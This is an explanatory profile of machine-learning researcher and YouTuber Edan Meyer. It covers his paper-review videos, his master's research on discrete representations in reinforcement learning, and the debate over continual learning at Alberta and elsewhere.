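# Edan Meyer: machine-learning YouTuber and reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta

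## The way into reinforcement learning, and the YouTube channel

Edan Meyer is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, who also reviews research papers on YouTube. Meyer works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, and especially on programs that keep learning as their surroundings change. Meyer earned a master's degree at Alberta in 2023, co-founded the company Intract, and then began a doctorate under Rich Sutton, one of the founders of the field.

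This outline comes from the University of Alberta's *Note to Prospective Students*, where Marlos C. Machado, one of Meyer's supervisors for the master's degree, lists his current and former students. Machado gives the order of events but only one date. He writes that Meyer came to Alberta from the University of Rochester, in New York State, but doesn't mention a degree, subject, dates or research there. Meyer's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, ejmejm, shows membership of an organisation called RocHack, which sounds like a Rochester programming group.

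The Alberta years are easier to date. The master's thesis, Meyer's *Characterizing Discrete Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has a graduation date of Fall 2023, and a research paper from the same period, *Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), followed that December. Machado gives no starting date for the doctorate. Meyer does appear with an Alberta affiliation among the five authors of a December 2025 paper on continual learning, by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*

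### Reinforcement learning in nine squares

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can without being told which action was right. Schwarz (2024), in *Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty*, gives the example of a robot cleaning a room, which must learn from feedback whether to start with the clothes, the windows or the bed.

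A smaller example is a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the top right. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives no reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose a move from what it observes. Before any learning, the policy might as well be random, and an agent moving at random needs 27 moves on average to reach the goal, compared with four by the shortest route.

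A common method for getting from 27 to four is for the agent to estimate the reward that lies ahead of every square, counting later reward for less. If each step of delay takes a tenth off, a square next to the goal is worth 1, a square two moves away 0.9, a square three moves away 0.81, and the starting corner 0.729. The agent starts without these numbers. The first time it enters the goal, it raises its estimate for the square it has just left. When it reaches that square from another one on a later attempt, it raises the estimate for the other square too. The estimates spread backwards from the goal until a policy of always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest estimate leads straight there. Researchers call the table of estimates a value function.

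An agent may also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after a given action. In the grid, this can be as simple as predicting that a move to the right leads one square to the right, but it still lets the agent compare two routes without taking either. This is very useful for robots because, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, running a partly trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe.

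Meyer notes in the thesis that a simple agent can do without value functions and world models, but every agent depends on its observations. An agent turns each observation into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, before using it, and changing the representation affects every other part of the agent. Much of Meyer's master's research follows from this point.

Now suppose the goal moves to the top left corner. An agent whose policy no longer changes will keep walking to the top right and collect nothing, however many attempts it gets. An agent that is still learning will lower its estimates for the empty corner and eventually look elsewhere. Continual learning is the study of systems that never stop adapting. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as learning from a stream of changing data instead of a fixed dataset, and notes that the learner doesn't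 have to gather the data through its own actions. A program that updates itself every night on the day's news would be a continual learner without doing any reinforcement learning. Meyer studies agents that do both continual and reinforcement learning.

### Alberta and Amii

Alberta, where Sutton is now a professor, was a natural place to take up reinforcement learning. Psychologists had long studied trial-and-error learning in animals, but computer versions were still at an early stage when Sutton and Andrew Barto began working on them at the University of Massachusetts. UMass Amherst credits the two with developing the field's conceptual and algorithmic foundations. In March 2025 they received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

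Much of the university's work in reinforcement learning is linked to Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. Amii and the university's reinforcement learning laboratory run a summer series of informal twenty-minute talks on early-stage ideas. Amii also offers an online reinforcement learning course taught by Martha White and Adam White, who was Meyer's other master's supervisor. According to the University of Alberta's *Marlos C. Machado, Ph.D*, Machado is an assistant professor and an Amii fellow, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

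The Alberta group also has its own research programme, set out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). The plan calls for algorithms that are uniform in time, meaning that whatever the agent does to learn, it does on every time step, with no training period after which learning ends. An agent built this way might learn slowly about the parts of its surroundings that look stable and speed up when they start to change. In the grid, it would make small corrections while the goal stays put and large ones in the first few attempts after the goal moves. The plan therefore emphasises continual learning in environments that keep changing and never end. Meyer's thesis appeared a year later, and its last set of experiments concerns agents in such environments.

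There is no record of how Meyer joined this group, but Machado's advice to applicants suggests the usual route. Most master's students in the department arrive without a supervisor, and Machado rarely commits to supervising one before they have spent at least a term there.

Meyer's public code from these years is modest and practical. *The (My) RL Cookbook* collects a few standard algorithms and test environments for judging how well a learned representation serves an agent, and Meyer describes its code as deliberately minimal. Of the four projects Meyer displays most prominently on GitHub, a template for starting reinforcement learning projects has the most stars from other users, with 36.

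### The channel

Meyer's YouTube channel explains research papers one at a time. Class Central, a directory of online courses, lists several of the videos with their chapter titles. Three of them, *This AI Learns from YouTube*, *Agent Learns to Do Reinforcement Learning* and *RL Foundation Models Are Coming!*, are about agents that learn to act. The channel has also covered language models that write code. *AlphaCode Explained* has thirteen chapters on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for solving programming-competition problems, including chapters on pretraining, sampling and copying.

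Class Central gives no upload dates or viewing figures for these videos, so there is no sound basis for saying when the channel began, how its subjects changed or how large its audience became. Some of the videos do have an earliest possible date. *This AI Learns from YouTube*, for example, cannot be older than the 2022 paper behind it.

ClearML, a company that sells software for managing machine-learning projects, may have sponsored two of the reviews. In both, the third chapter is titled "ClearML" and comes just before the explanation of the method, a common place for an advertisement in a YouTube video. The chapter title alone does not prove that the company paid.

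### One review in detail: learning Minecraft from video

*This AI Learns from YouTube* is about OpenAI's method for training an agent to play Minecraft. Getting a diamond in the game is a popular test for agents because it takes so many steps. The player makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Hafner and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

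*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, starts from a gap in the available data. A language model can learn from internet text because the text includes the next word, which is what the model has to predict. Videos of people playing games are also plentiful, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Robotics and ordinary computer use have the same problem.

OpenAI's team paid freelance contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2022), the team used about 2,000 hours of this footage, along with the recorded actions, to train an inverse dynamics model, which works out from video which action the player took. The team then used the model to label the actions in 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from YouTube.

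Two thousand hours is ample because the inverse dynamics model mostly has to learn the game's controls, which is much easier than learning to play. It infers each action from the frames before and after it. If the character is standing in a field in one frame and the inventory is open in the next, the player must have pressed E. A policy has to choose the action before there is any result, so it must learn something about what players are trying to do.

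The team put the labelling model's accuracy at over 90 percent for keyboard and mouse commands. How much the remaining errors matter depends largely on whether they are random. Random errors should largely average out over 70,000 hours. But if the model regularly mislabels one particular action, such as a rare click in the crafting menu, the policy will learn the mistake as though human players had made it. The overall percentage can't distinguish these cases, since a model could score well on common actions like walking while doing badly on the rare ones needed to get diamonds.

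Once the video has labels, the agent can learn by imitation, a method called behavioural cloning. The policy takes the frames up to a given moment and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training raises the probability of the labelled action, usually by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.69 if the policy gave the labelled action a 50 percent chance, and about 0.11 if it gave it 90 percent. The policy in this case was a neural network with 500 million trainable parameters. Further cloning on selected footage can turn a general player towards a particular kind of play.

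A policy trained only by cloning, though, will play like the average YouTube player, who often isn't looking for diamonds. Reinforcement learning comes next, in which the agent plays the game itself and rewards strengthen whatever led to progress.

The order matters because an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. In the nine-square grid, a random policy finds the goal within a few dozen moves, and learning can start from there. In Minecraft, a random policy will effectively never produce a diamond. Discounting makes the problem worse. Hafner and colleagues' own later Minecraft agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away keeps 74 percent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 5 percent. At 20,000 steps, the remaining fraction is around one part in 10^26, so a single reward at the end would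 have effectively no influence on the agent's first steps. Imitation helps because the agent can already chop wood and make tools when reinforcement learning begins, so it receives intermediate rewards often enough to learn from them.

The resulting agent obtained diamonds and made diamond tools.

Meyer's 21-minute review, *This AI Learns from YouTube*, has eleven chapters that largely follow the order of training. It starts with the paper's abstract and goal, the methods and the first results, then covers fine-tuning by behavioural cloning, followed by reinforcement learning. This order suits newcomers, who see what imitation achieves before reinforcement learning is introduced. Meyer then shows footage of the agent and discusses the method's efficiency and text conditioning, which means steering the agent with written instructions. The video ends with a summary and a chapter titled "Criticisms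 & Thoughts", though Class Central's listing does not include the criticisms themselves.

### The same task three years later

By 2025, Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found a different use for the unlabelled video. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded data. Baker and colleagues' agent had needed reinforcement learning in the game, so the fair comparison is with the version of VPT that also learned only from recordings. Hafner and colleagues report a substantial improvement over that version with a hundredth of the data.

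Baker and colleagues used video to train a policy to imitate players. Hafner and colleagues used it to train a world model to predict what happens next, which reduces the need for action labels. Most of what a world model must learn, such as that a struck block breaks or that a crafting table opens a menu, is visible on the screen even when the player's key presses are unknown. The model needs only a small amount of footage with recorded actions to connect the keys to their effects. When a clip has no recorded actions, a learned placeholder replaces the action.

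Training runs in three phases. The world model first learns to predict video. The team then adds a policy, which learns by imitation from the recordings, and a reward model, which learns to predict the reward. In the last phase, the policy trains inside the world model. It chooses actions, the world model generates the resulting frames, and the reward model scores them. The policy then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The method ignores the size of the difference so that tasks with large rewards do not dominate those with small ones. A penalty keeps the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point.

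This works only if the imagined game resembles the real one. If a world model gets the rules wrong, a policy can learn to collect rewards that do not exist. Hafner and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier world models to this kind of inaccuracy about objects and their interactions, and most of their technical work aims to remove it.

Unlike the Alberta programme, both systems train an agent for a game whose rules stay the same, and neither is designed to keep learning indefinitely. If the makers of Minecraft changed the recipe for a pickaxe, someone would have to train the agent further.

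### Agents that learn how to learn

Meyer also reviewed work on agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks. Class Central's listing for the video *Agent Learns to Do Reinforcement Learning* does not name the paper it covers, and the chapter titles are too general to identify it. The titles do show that Meyer opens with reasons for liking the paper, gives an overview of the algorithm, and then goes through results on bandits, robustness and speed.

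A bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. The agent faces several levers, each of which pays out with a probability unknown to the agent, and must decide how many pulls to use to find the best one. Suppose one lever pays 30 percent of the time and another 70 percent. An agent that settles on a lever after one pull of each will sometimes get stuck with the worse one, but testing both equally forever wastes half the pulls. A programmer can write a rule for balancing these risks. The video's title suggests instead training an agent on many bandits until it finds a good rule by itself, which it can then apply to levers it has never seen. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

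Meyer returns to the same idea in *RL Foundation Models Are Coming!*, which has chapters on meta-learning, memory, distillation (training one network to reproduce the behaviour of another) and automatic curricula, in which a program picks training tasks of suitable difficulty as the agent improves. Memory matters because an agent can only adapt to a new task if it keeps track of what it has already tried. Meta-learning is somewhat related to the continual learning that Meyer went on to study, since both concern agents that must cope with change. But a meta-learning agent may do all its slow learning in advance and rely on memory afterwards, whereas a continual learner never finishes its slow learning.

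There is no known dated statement by Meyer on language models, general AI or AI risk. The closest thing to a forecast is the title of his YouTube video *RL Foundation Models Are Coming!*, which is weak evidence of his considered opinion.

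## Master's research on discrete representations, 2023–2024

In his master's thesis, Meyer studied whether an agent learns better when it represents the world as categories instead of continuous numbers. In a nine-square grid, for example, an agent could describe its position with two numbers, one for the column and one for the row. It could also use a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the square it occupies and a 0 for each of the others. Such a list is called a one-hot vector, the simplest discrete representation.

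Both descriptions identify the square exactly, but they make different things easy to learn. If a wall separates two neighbouring squares, one may be close to the goal and the other a long walk away. Their coordinates are almost the same, so a network working from coordinates has to learn a function that drops sharply between them. A network given one-hot vectors can learn a separate number for each square, but what it learns about one square then doesn't carry over to the neighbours.

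The idea is much older than deep learning. Meyer traces it to tile coding, in which a programmer writes the rule that turns an observation into several one-hot vectors. Later, Liang, Machado and colleagues wrote a function that lists which patterns of pixels appear on an Atari screen. A simple linear learner using that list played nearly as well as a deep network working from the pixels. But the list had millions of entries, many of them probably useless, so Meyer studied agents that learn their own categories.

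According to Meyer, only one result had clearly shown that learned categories help in reinforcement learning. It involved DreamerV2, an Atari-playing predecessor of Dreamer 4. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues gave this agent a representation made of 32 choices, each from 32 categories. They compared it on 55 games with a version that used continuous numbers drawn from bell curves instead. The version with categories did better on 42 games, worse on eight and tied on five.

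The team did not know why, but offered several guesses. One was that categories suit a world with distinct outcomes. If a door might open or stay shut, a model can give each category half the probability, whereas a single bell curve has to spread over both outcomes and everything in between. Another was that it helps for a representation to be sparse, meaning mostly zeros.

"Only" may be a little strong, since *DreamingV2* (2022) also compared discrete and continuous representations, in world models with and without image reconstruction. But both comparisons took place inside large agents with many interacting parts, and Meyer's contribution was to study those parts separately.

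In the acknowledgements, Meyer credits the teaching of supervisors Machado and White with shaping the direction and structure of the research, and thanks Levi Lelis, a defence committee member, for suggesting improvements. Meyer also thanks Sutton for teaching "how to think big by first thinking small". The thesis takes roughly that approach, using toy grids to study agents in worlds too large for them to model.

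### From an image to a list of categories

The agents in the thesis receive their grids as images. An image from the smallest grid is 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 6,912 numbers. Meyer used autoencoders to shorten this list. In an autoencoder, one neural network, the encoder, turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, produces an approximation of the image from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between the original image and the approximation. Because the encoder's list is short, it has to keep the information most useful for reproducing the image, such as the positions of the walls and the agent.

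An ordinary autoencoder produces continuous numbers. To get categories, Meyer used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which adds a step between the encoder and the decoder:

1. The encoder's output is a set of short vectors, one for each of several positions.
2. The VQ-VAE compares each vector with a codebook, a learned list of standard vectors, and finds the nearest entry.
3. It replaces the vector with that entry and notes the entry's index.
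4. The decoder redraws the image from the replacements.

Suppose there are three positions and a codebook of four entries, numbered from zero: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the encoder produces (0.2, 0.9) at the first position, the nearest entry is (0, 1), which has index 2. If it produces (0.1, −0.1) and (0.8, 1.1) at the other two, the nearest entries have indices 0 and 3. The image is then represented by the indices (2, 0, 3).

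Meyer's agents receive these indices in one-hot form. Index 2 becomes 0010, index 0 becomes 1000 and index 3 becomes 0001, so the whole representation is 001010000001, twelve numbers of which three are ones. Each position has four options, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states.

A tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so it provides no information about how to improve the encoder. The VQ-VAE therefore passes the decoder's training signal straight back to the encoder, as if no replacement had happened. An extra penalty keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries, so ignoring the replacement causes little error.

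The actual representations are much larger than the example. By Meyer's count, an image of the crossing grid takes nine choices among 1,024 entries, or 90 bits of information. That takes little computer storage, but in one-hot form it becomes 9,216 numbers, compared with 256 for the ordinary autoencoder. Ninety bits is also far more than the task needs, because the crossing grid has only 172 distinct states, which eight bits could tell apart.

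### Predicting what happens next

All the experiments use Minigrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The empty grid is a room with 64 states. The crossing grid has a wall with a gap in it. In the door key grid, which has 292 states, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. In the crossing and door key grids, every action has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a different, random one, so a world model has to learn several possible outcomes for each move.

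For the first experiment, Meyer collected a million random moves by an agent, trained both kinds of autoencoder on the images, and froze the autoencoders. A separate world model learned to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. Meyer then tested the world models on behaviour unlike the random moves. In the door key grid, for instance, the test policy walked straight to the goal. Each world model simulated 10,000 attempts of 30 steps, using its prediction at each step as the input for the next.

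With random outcomes, no single prediction is correct, so Meyer compared how often the agent was in each state at each step, in reality and in the model's imagination. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

p(x) is the real share of attempts in state x, and q(x) is the share the model predicts. The divergence is zero if the shares match. If half of the real attempts are on each side of a wall and the model puts 90 percent on one side, the divergence is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If the model puts 99 percent there, it rises to 1.61. The divergence is therefore large when the model gives almost no probability to something that often happens.

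Meyer plotted 16 to 30 runs per method, each with a newly trained autoencoder and world model. Both methods were nearly perfect in the empty grid, but in the other two, the discrete world model was more accurate after just a few steps. In the continuous model's simulations, the agent rarely got through the gap in the crossing grid. In the door key grid, it was slow to pick up the key and then struggled to pass through the door. An agent moving at random seldom does these things, so the discrete model's advantage was largest for events that were rare in the training data.

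Meyer next varied the size of the world model, with 14 to 20 runs at each size. Above a certain size, the two methods were indistinguishable, but as the models shrank, the continuous one got worse faster. The continuous representation could therefore support an accurate model, given a large enough network. Meyer argues that an agent in a world much larger than itself will never have one.

Meyer also concludes that discrete representations allow a good world model with fewer parameters. This is harder to accept, because the experiment measures size by the number of hidden units per layer, and a one-hot vector needs many more connections to each unit. At the sizes used in the main crossing experiment, the discrete model's first layer has about 295,000 weights for the representation, while the continuous model's has about 8,000. But the extra weights alone probably don't explain the discrete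 model's better results, because Meyer also tried a continuous representation of 9,216 numbers in the crossing grid, and it did no better than one of 256.

### The same information in two encodings

A VQ-VAE might store more useful information than an ordinary autoencoder, in which case the one-hot form would be irrelevant. Meyer tested this by comparing two ways of passing on the VQ-VAE's output. In the worked example, the indices (2, 0, 3) could be passed on as the one-hot vector 001010000001 or as the codebook entries themselves, (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both forms carry the same information, because anyone with the codebook can convert one into the other. Meyer also made them equally long by using a codebook of 64 entries with 64 numbers each.

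Over 30 runs per method, the world models that used codebook entries, which Meyer calls quantised vectors, did badly in both the crossing and door key grids. In the door key grid, they almost never picked up the key. The encoding clearly matters, even when the information is the same.

The two methods also used different training losses. The one-hot model treated prediction as classification and used cross-entropy, which penalises giving the right category a low probability. The quantised model learned by reducing squared error. Meyer reports in a footnote that squared error made little difference to the accuracy of the discrete models, so the choice of loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but later work gives a reason to keep it in mind.

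### Learning to act, and learning again

A more accurate world model doesn't guarantee better behaviour, and Meyer doesn't claim it would here. The remaining experiments drop the world model and train a policy directly on the representations. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one round of updates. Meyer tuned PPO for the continuous agent and gave the discrete agent the same settings, which if anything favours the continuous agent.

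At first, with 30 runs per method, the continuous agent learned faster in the crossing grid, and the two agents did not differ significantly in the door key grid. Meyer found that the VQ-VAE was learning its representation more slowly than the ordinary autoencoder. When both agents had time to learn their representations before PPO began, the discrete agent was clearly faster in both grids.

The last set of experiments came closest to continual learning. The walls and objects moved to random new positions every 40,000 steps in the crossing grid and every 100,000 in the door key grid, while the goal stayed in place. Each change made the old policy inadequate, and the agents took longer to reach the goal until they adapted. On average over 30 runs, the discrete agent adapted faster and did better on all ten layouts in both grids. The VQ-VAE's reconstruction error also rose less when the layout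 changed, which suggests that its categories carried over better.

The discrete agent still needed its head start of 200,000 steps in the crossing grid and 500,000 in the door key grid, each as long as five layouts. Meyer argues that faster adaptation over a lifetime easily makes up for this delay. This is reasonable for an agent that runs long enough, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the continuous agent had to wait just as long before it started learning to act. A fairer comparison would let each agent start when it was ready and add up the rewards.

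Meyer compared these agents with two others in the changing grids. One learned from the reward alone, without an autoencoder's task of redrawing its input, and did far worse. The other used Fuzzy Tiling Activations (FTA), which divide a number's range into bins and represent the number as a vector with one entry per bin. The entry for the number's own bin is high, entries for nearby bins are sometimes partly active, and the rest are zero, so the vector is sparse but not strictly discrete. FTA performed better than the ordinary autoencoder but worse than the VQ-VAE. The VQ-VAE was best on nine of the ten crossing layouts and all ten door key layouts, while FTA beat the ordinary autoencoder on all ten crossing layouts and seven of the door key layouts.

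### Two explanations

In the thesis, Meyer proposes one mechanism for all of these results. An agent has to learn functions, such as the one from the current state to the best action, and Meyer hypothesizes that these functions are often simpler when they start from discrete representations. If so, a small network could learn more of the world, and an agent would need less experience to learn a policy. The example of the two squares on either side of a wall fits this idea well. But Meyer had no way to measure the complexity of the functions, so the hypothesis was not tested directly. Meyer also suggests that the benefit might come from sparsity rather than discreteness.

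*Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning*, the paper accepted at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, covers the same three settings but gives a more cautious explanation of the cause, attributing it to the information in the representation and "potentially the encoding". This is a better reading of the control experiment, because holding the information fixed shows that the encoding matters but can't rule out that the VQ-VAE's information is also better than the ordinary autoencoder's.

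The control also cannot show that discreteness itself helps, because the quantised vectors come from a fixed set of possibilities too, and they did badly. Unlike them, the one-hot vectors are sparse and binary, and the paper attributes the encoding's benefit to these properties. FTA's good performance in the thesis supports this explanation. The thesis made comparisons with FTA and with the agent that learns only from reward in changing grids only, and the paper extends them to the earlier experiments.

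### Beyond the grids

The three grids have 528 states between them, and their underlying code already describes them with discrete values, which could favour an agent that uses discrete representations. The experiments also rely on one encoder design, one kind of world model and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Meyer acknowledges that the work does little to show how far the results extend, and suggests trying fully continuous environments. The best evidence for larger problems at the time was DreamerV3, the next agent in Hafner's series, which also used discrete representations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 learned over 150 tasks with fixed settings, but the agent's overall success is weak evidence of how much its discrete representations contributed.

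*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to the one Meyer had suggested, using agents that control simulated robots with smoothly moving joints. The agents needed considerably less experience to learn with discrete representations than with continuous ones, which supports Meyer's general finding outside the grids.

Scannell and colleagues, however, found almost the opposite of Meyer's result on encoding, with codebook entries working better than one-hot vectors. The agent failed to learn at all when the part that predicts the next state used one-hot vectors. When only the other parts used them, the agent needed no more experience on most tasks than with codebook entries, but training took much longer.

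The most likely reason for the disagreement is that robot joint positions, unlike the states of a door, have a natural order. A half-bent knee lies between a straight one and a fully bent one. Scannell and colleagues used a fixed codebook whose entries form a regular lattice, five levels by three, so similar positions can have similar codes. One-hot vectors lose this similarity because any two of them are equally far apart. Meyer's learned codebook had no such built-in order to lose. The training also differed: Scannell and colleagues' model predicted codebook entries by classification, while Meyer's quantised model used squared error. Meyer's preference for one-hot vectors therefore probably holds for only some environments and codebooks.

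Training by classification may account for some of the benefit usually attributed to discrete representations. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the two separately in agents that learn from recorded data and must handle new tasks. Across nine environments, with six runs in each, making the representation discrete did not help by itself, but training the world model by classification did. Meyer's footnote about squared error is some evidence that the grids are different, but the thesis gives no figures for that comparison.

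Other researchers have built world models without discrete representations. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) suggests that discrete representations help some world models by preventing collapse, in which an encoder gives nearly the same output for every observation. A model that prevents collapse in another way would not need them for that purpose. Preventing collapse can't explain why discrete representations helped in Meyer's grid experiments, because an autoencoder with a collapsed representation could not reconstruct its images.

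Hafner's series has since gone back to continuous numbers. Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4's encoder compresses video into continuous representations, and that its world model predicts the next one by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in four steps. Different noise can lead to different outcomes, so the model can predict either an open door or a shut one without a category for each. That removes one of the reasons for using categories in 2020. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can do very well without them, but too much else changed between the two agents to settle Meyer's comparison. Meyer found that the advantage of categories disappears once the world model is large enough for its world.

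The strongest later evidence supports sparsity. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) added a layer that divides a representation into groups and makes the numbers in each group positive and sum to one. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the largest number dominates. At a temperature of 1, the group (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and at 0.5 it becomes roughly (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), which is nearly one-hot. The layer never makes a group exactly one-hot, so it needs none of the VQ-VAE's workarounds. It helped PPO and two other algorithms learn from less experience on tasks including Atari games and simulated humanoid robots.

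Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested the layer on a task that resembles Meyer's changing grids. They trained a network to label photographs and shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, so the network repeatedly had to replace what it had learned. An ordinary network had more and more units that stopped responding, and its representation became less varied. The near-one-hot layer reduced both problems.

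## Intract, doctoral study and continual learning, 2023–2026

After the master's degree, Meyer co-founded Intract with Subhojeet Pramanik, a fellow student who also finished in 2023 and had the same supervisors. Machado's student list on the University of Alberta website gives this as the first position for both of them. Amii's staff profile of Pramanik describes Intract as an AI startup and says his master's research was also about continual reinforcement learning. It is not known what Intract made, when it operated or whether it still exists.

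Meyer has since begun the doctorate with Sutton, and Pramanik has also moved to a new role. Machado lists Pramanik as a researcher at the company Softmax, while Amii lists Pramanik as one of its scientists, so one of the entries is probably out of date.

Meyer's choice of supervisor and the December 2025 paper *The World Is Bigger!* suggest that Meyer now works mainly on continual learning, but there is no recent statement from Meyer to confirm it. The *Meyer, Edan* page on the bibliography site ML Anthology lists only that paper, but the page is incomplete, since it leaves out the 2024 paper on discrete representations.

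The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, left the AI company Keen Technologies to start their own company, Oak Lab, in Toronto. Nothing on record connects Meyer with Oak Lab.

### Sutton's case for never stopping

The second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps is continual deep learning, which means continual learning with neural networks. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls this step "almost the most important", because an agent that could do it could also keep its world model up to date. The second half of the plan is about abstractions, such as treating a flight to another city as one action instead of a long series of muscle movements.

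Sutton wants agents to keep learning because of the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in a short paper in 2024. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, if an agent in a maze of a thousand squares can remember the best move for only nine, no fixed choice of nine will serve it well. It does better to remember the moves for nearby squares and overwrite them as it travels.

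Sutton complains that language models don't do this, because their weights never change once people are using them. Javed is more careful. He accepts extensive training before release and objects only to stopping there, and he mentions that the code editor Cursor does update its autocomplete model from users' behaviour. But Cursor pools data from many people, which is little help to someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Javed illustrates what is missing with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it again by watching their feet.

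Updating a network after every example can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy has two parts. In the first, the agent learns a separate step size for every weight, which sets how far that weight moves in response to an error. Most step sizes should end up tiny, so a new example changes only a few weights. The second part adds new units, because ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up that initial variety. Continual backprop, an algorithm Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding freshly randomised units, and training then determines which are useful.

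Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but this is a forecast. He hopes to combine the two parts well over the next couple of years. His talk *The Oak Architecture*, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, described a design in which every component learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size.

Sutton also overstated what is missing elsewhere when he told his interviewers that no agent has learned a model and then planned with it. Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft and trained its policy inside it, comes close to doing this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, which is easier to defend.

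### The bet on varied training

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh describes the opposite bet, which he attributes to the leading AI companies. They train a model on millions of tasks with checkable answers, across thousands of environments, in the hope that it becomes a general problem solver. Its weights can stay fixed after release because whatever it needs to know about a particular job goes into its context window, the material it can consult while it works. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, the model needs a context window that holds six months of work. On this view, slow learning during training matters little because the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

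In the maze, this means giving the agent a notebook and enough practice in other mazes to use it well. This approach is close to the meta-learning that Meyer covered on YouTube. It is also compatible with the big world hypothesis, since someone can agree that no agent will ever know the whole world and still think a notebook is enough. The two sides disagree about whether a growing memory can replace changing weights.

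Dwarkesh doubts that it can, partly because context takes so much memory. He calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token (roughly a word or part of one) in its context. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, which at that rate would fill 320 gigabytes. In training, the same model kept about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. Dwarkesh thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, because it forces the learner to keep the general lesson and discard the transcript. Newer designs use less memory for context, as he acknowledges, so the memory argument is weaker than the figures for one old model suggest.

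His other main argument is that some tasks can't be repeated. A thousand copies of a coding agent can attempt the same problem from the same starting point, and comparing the attempts during training shows which choices helped, but nobody can rerun an election with a different speech. If practice on repeatable tasks doesn't carry over to unrepeatable ones, the agent has to learn from the little experience it gets on the job. As Dwarkesh says, whether it carries over is an open empirical question. His evidence that it may not is thin. It rests partly on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they serve longer contexts than they were trained on.

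Dwarkesh and Javed disagree about what to do next. Dwarkesh expects companies to deploy the agents they already have and train the lessons of each session back into the weights. Javed thinks the new algorithms need a model trained from scratch, because the model has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.

### Putting the agent inside the world

*The World Is Bigger!* is an attempt to express the big world hypothesis mathematically. Lewandowski and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as a spotlight paper. Meyer is the third author, Machado is the last, and Sutton is not an author. There is no record of who did which part.

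Earlier researchers had made the world bigger than the agent by limiting the agent. Some limited its memory, computing time or energy. Others limited the size of its network, and Lewandowski and colleagues cite Meyer's master's research as an example. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limited the amount of information the agent can hold, which is hard to measure outside simple cases. All these limits are somewhat arbitrary, and they rule out making the agent larger, which has been one of the main sources of progress in machine learning. They also make the need for continual learning look temporary, because the agent in the maze could learn it once and stop learning if it could remember a thousand squares instead of nine.

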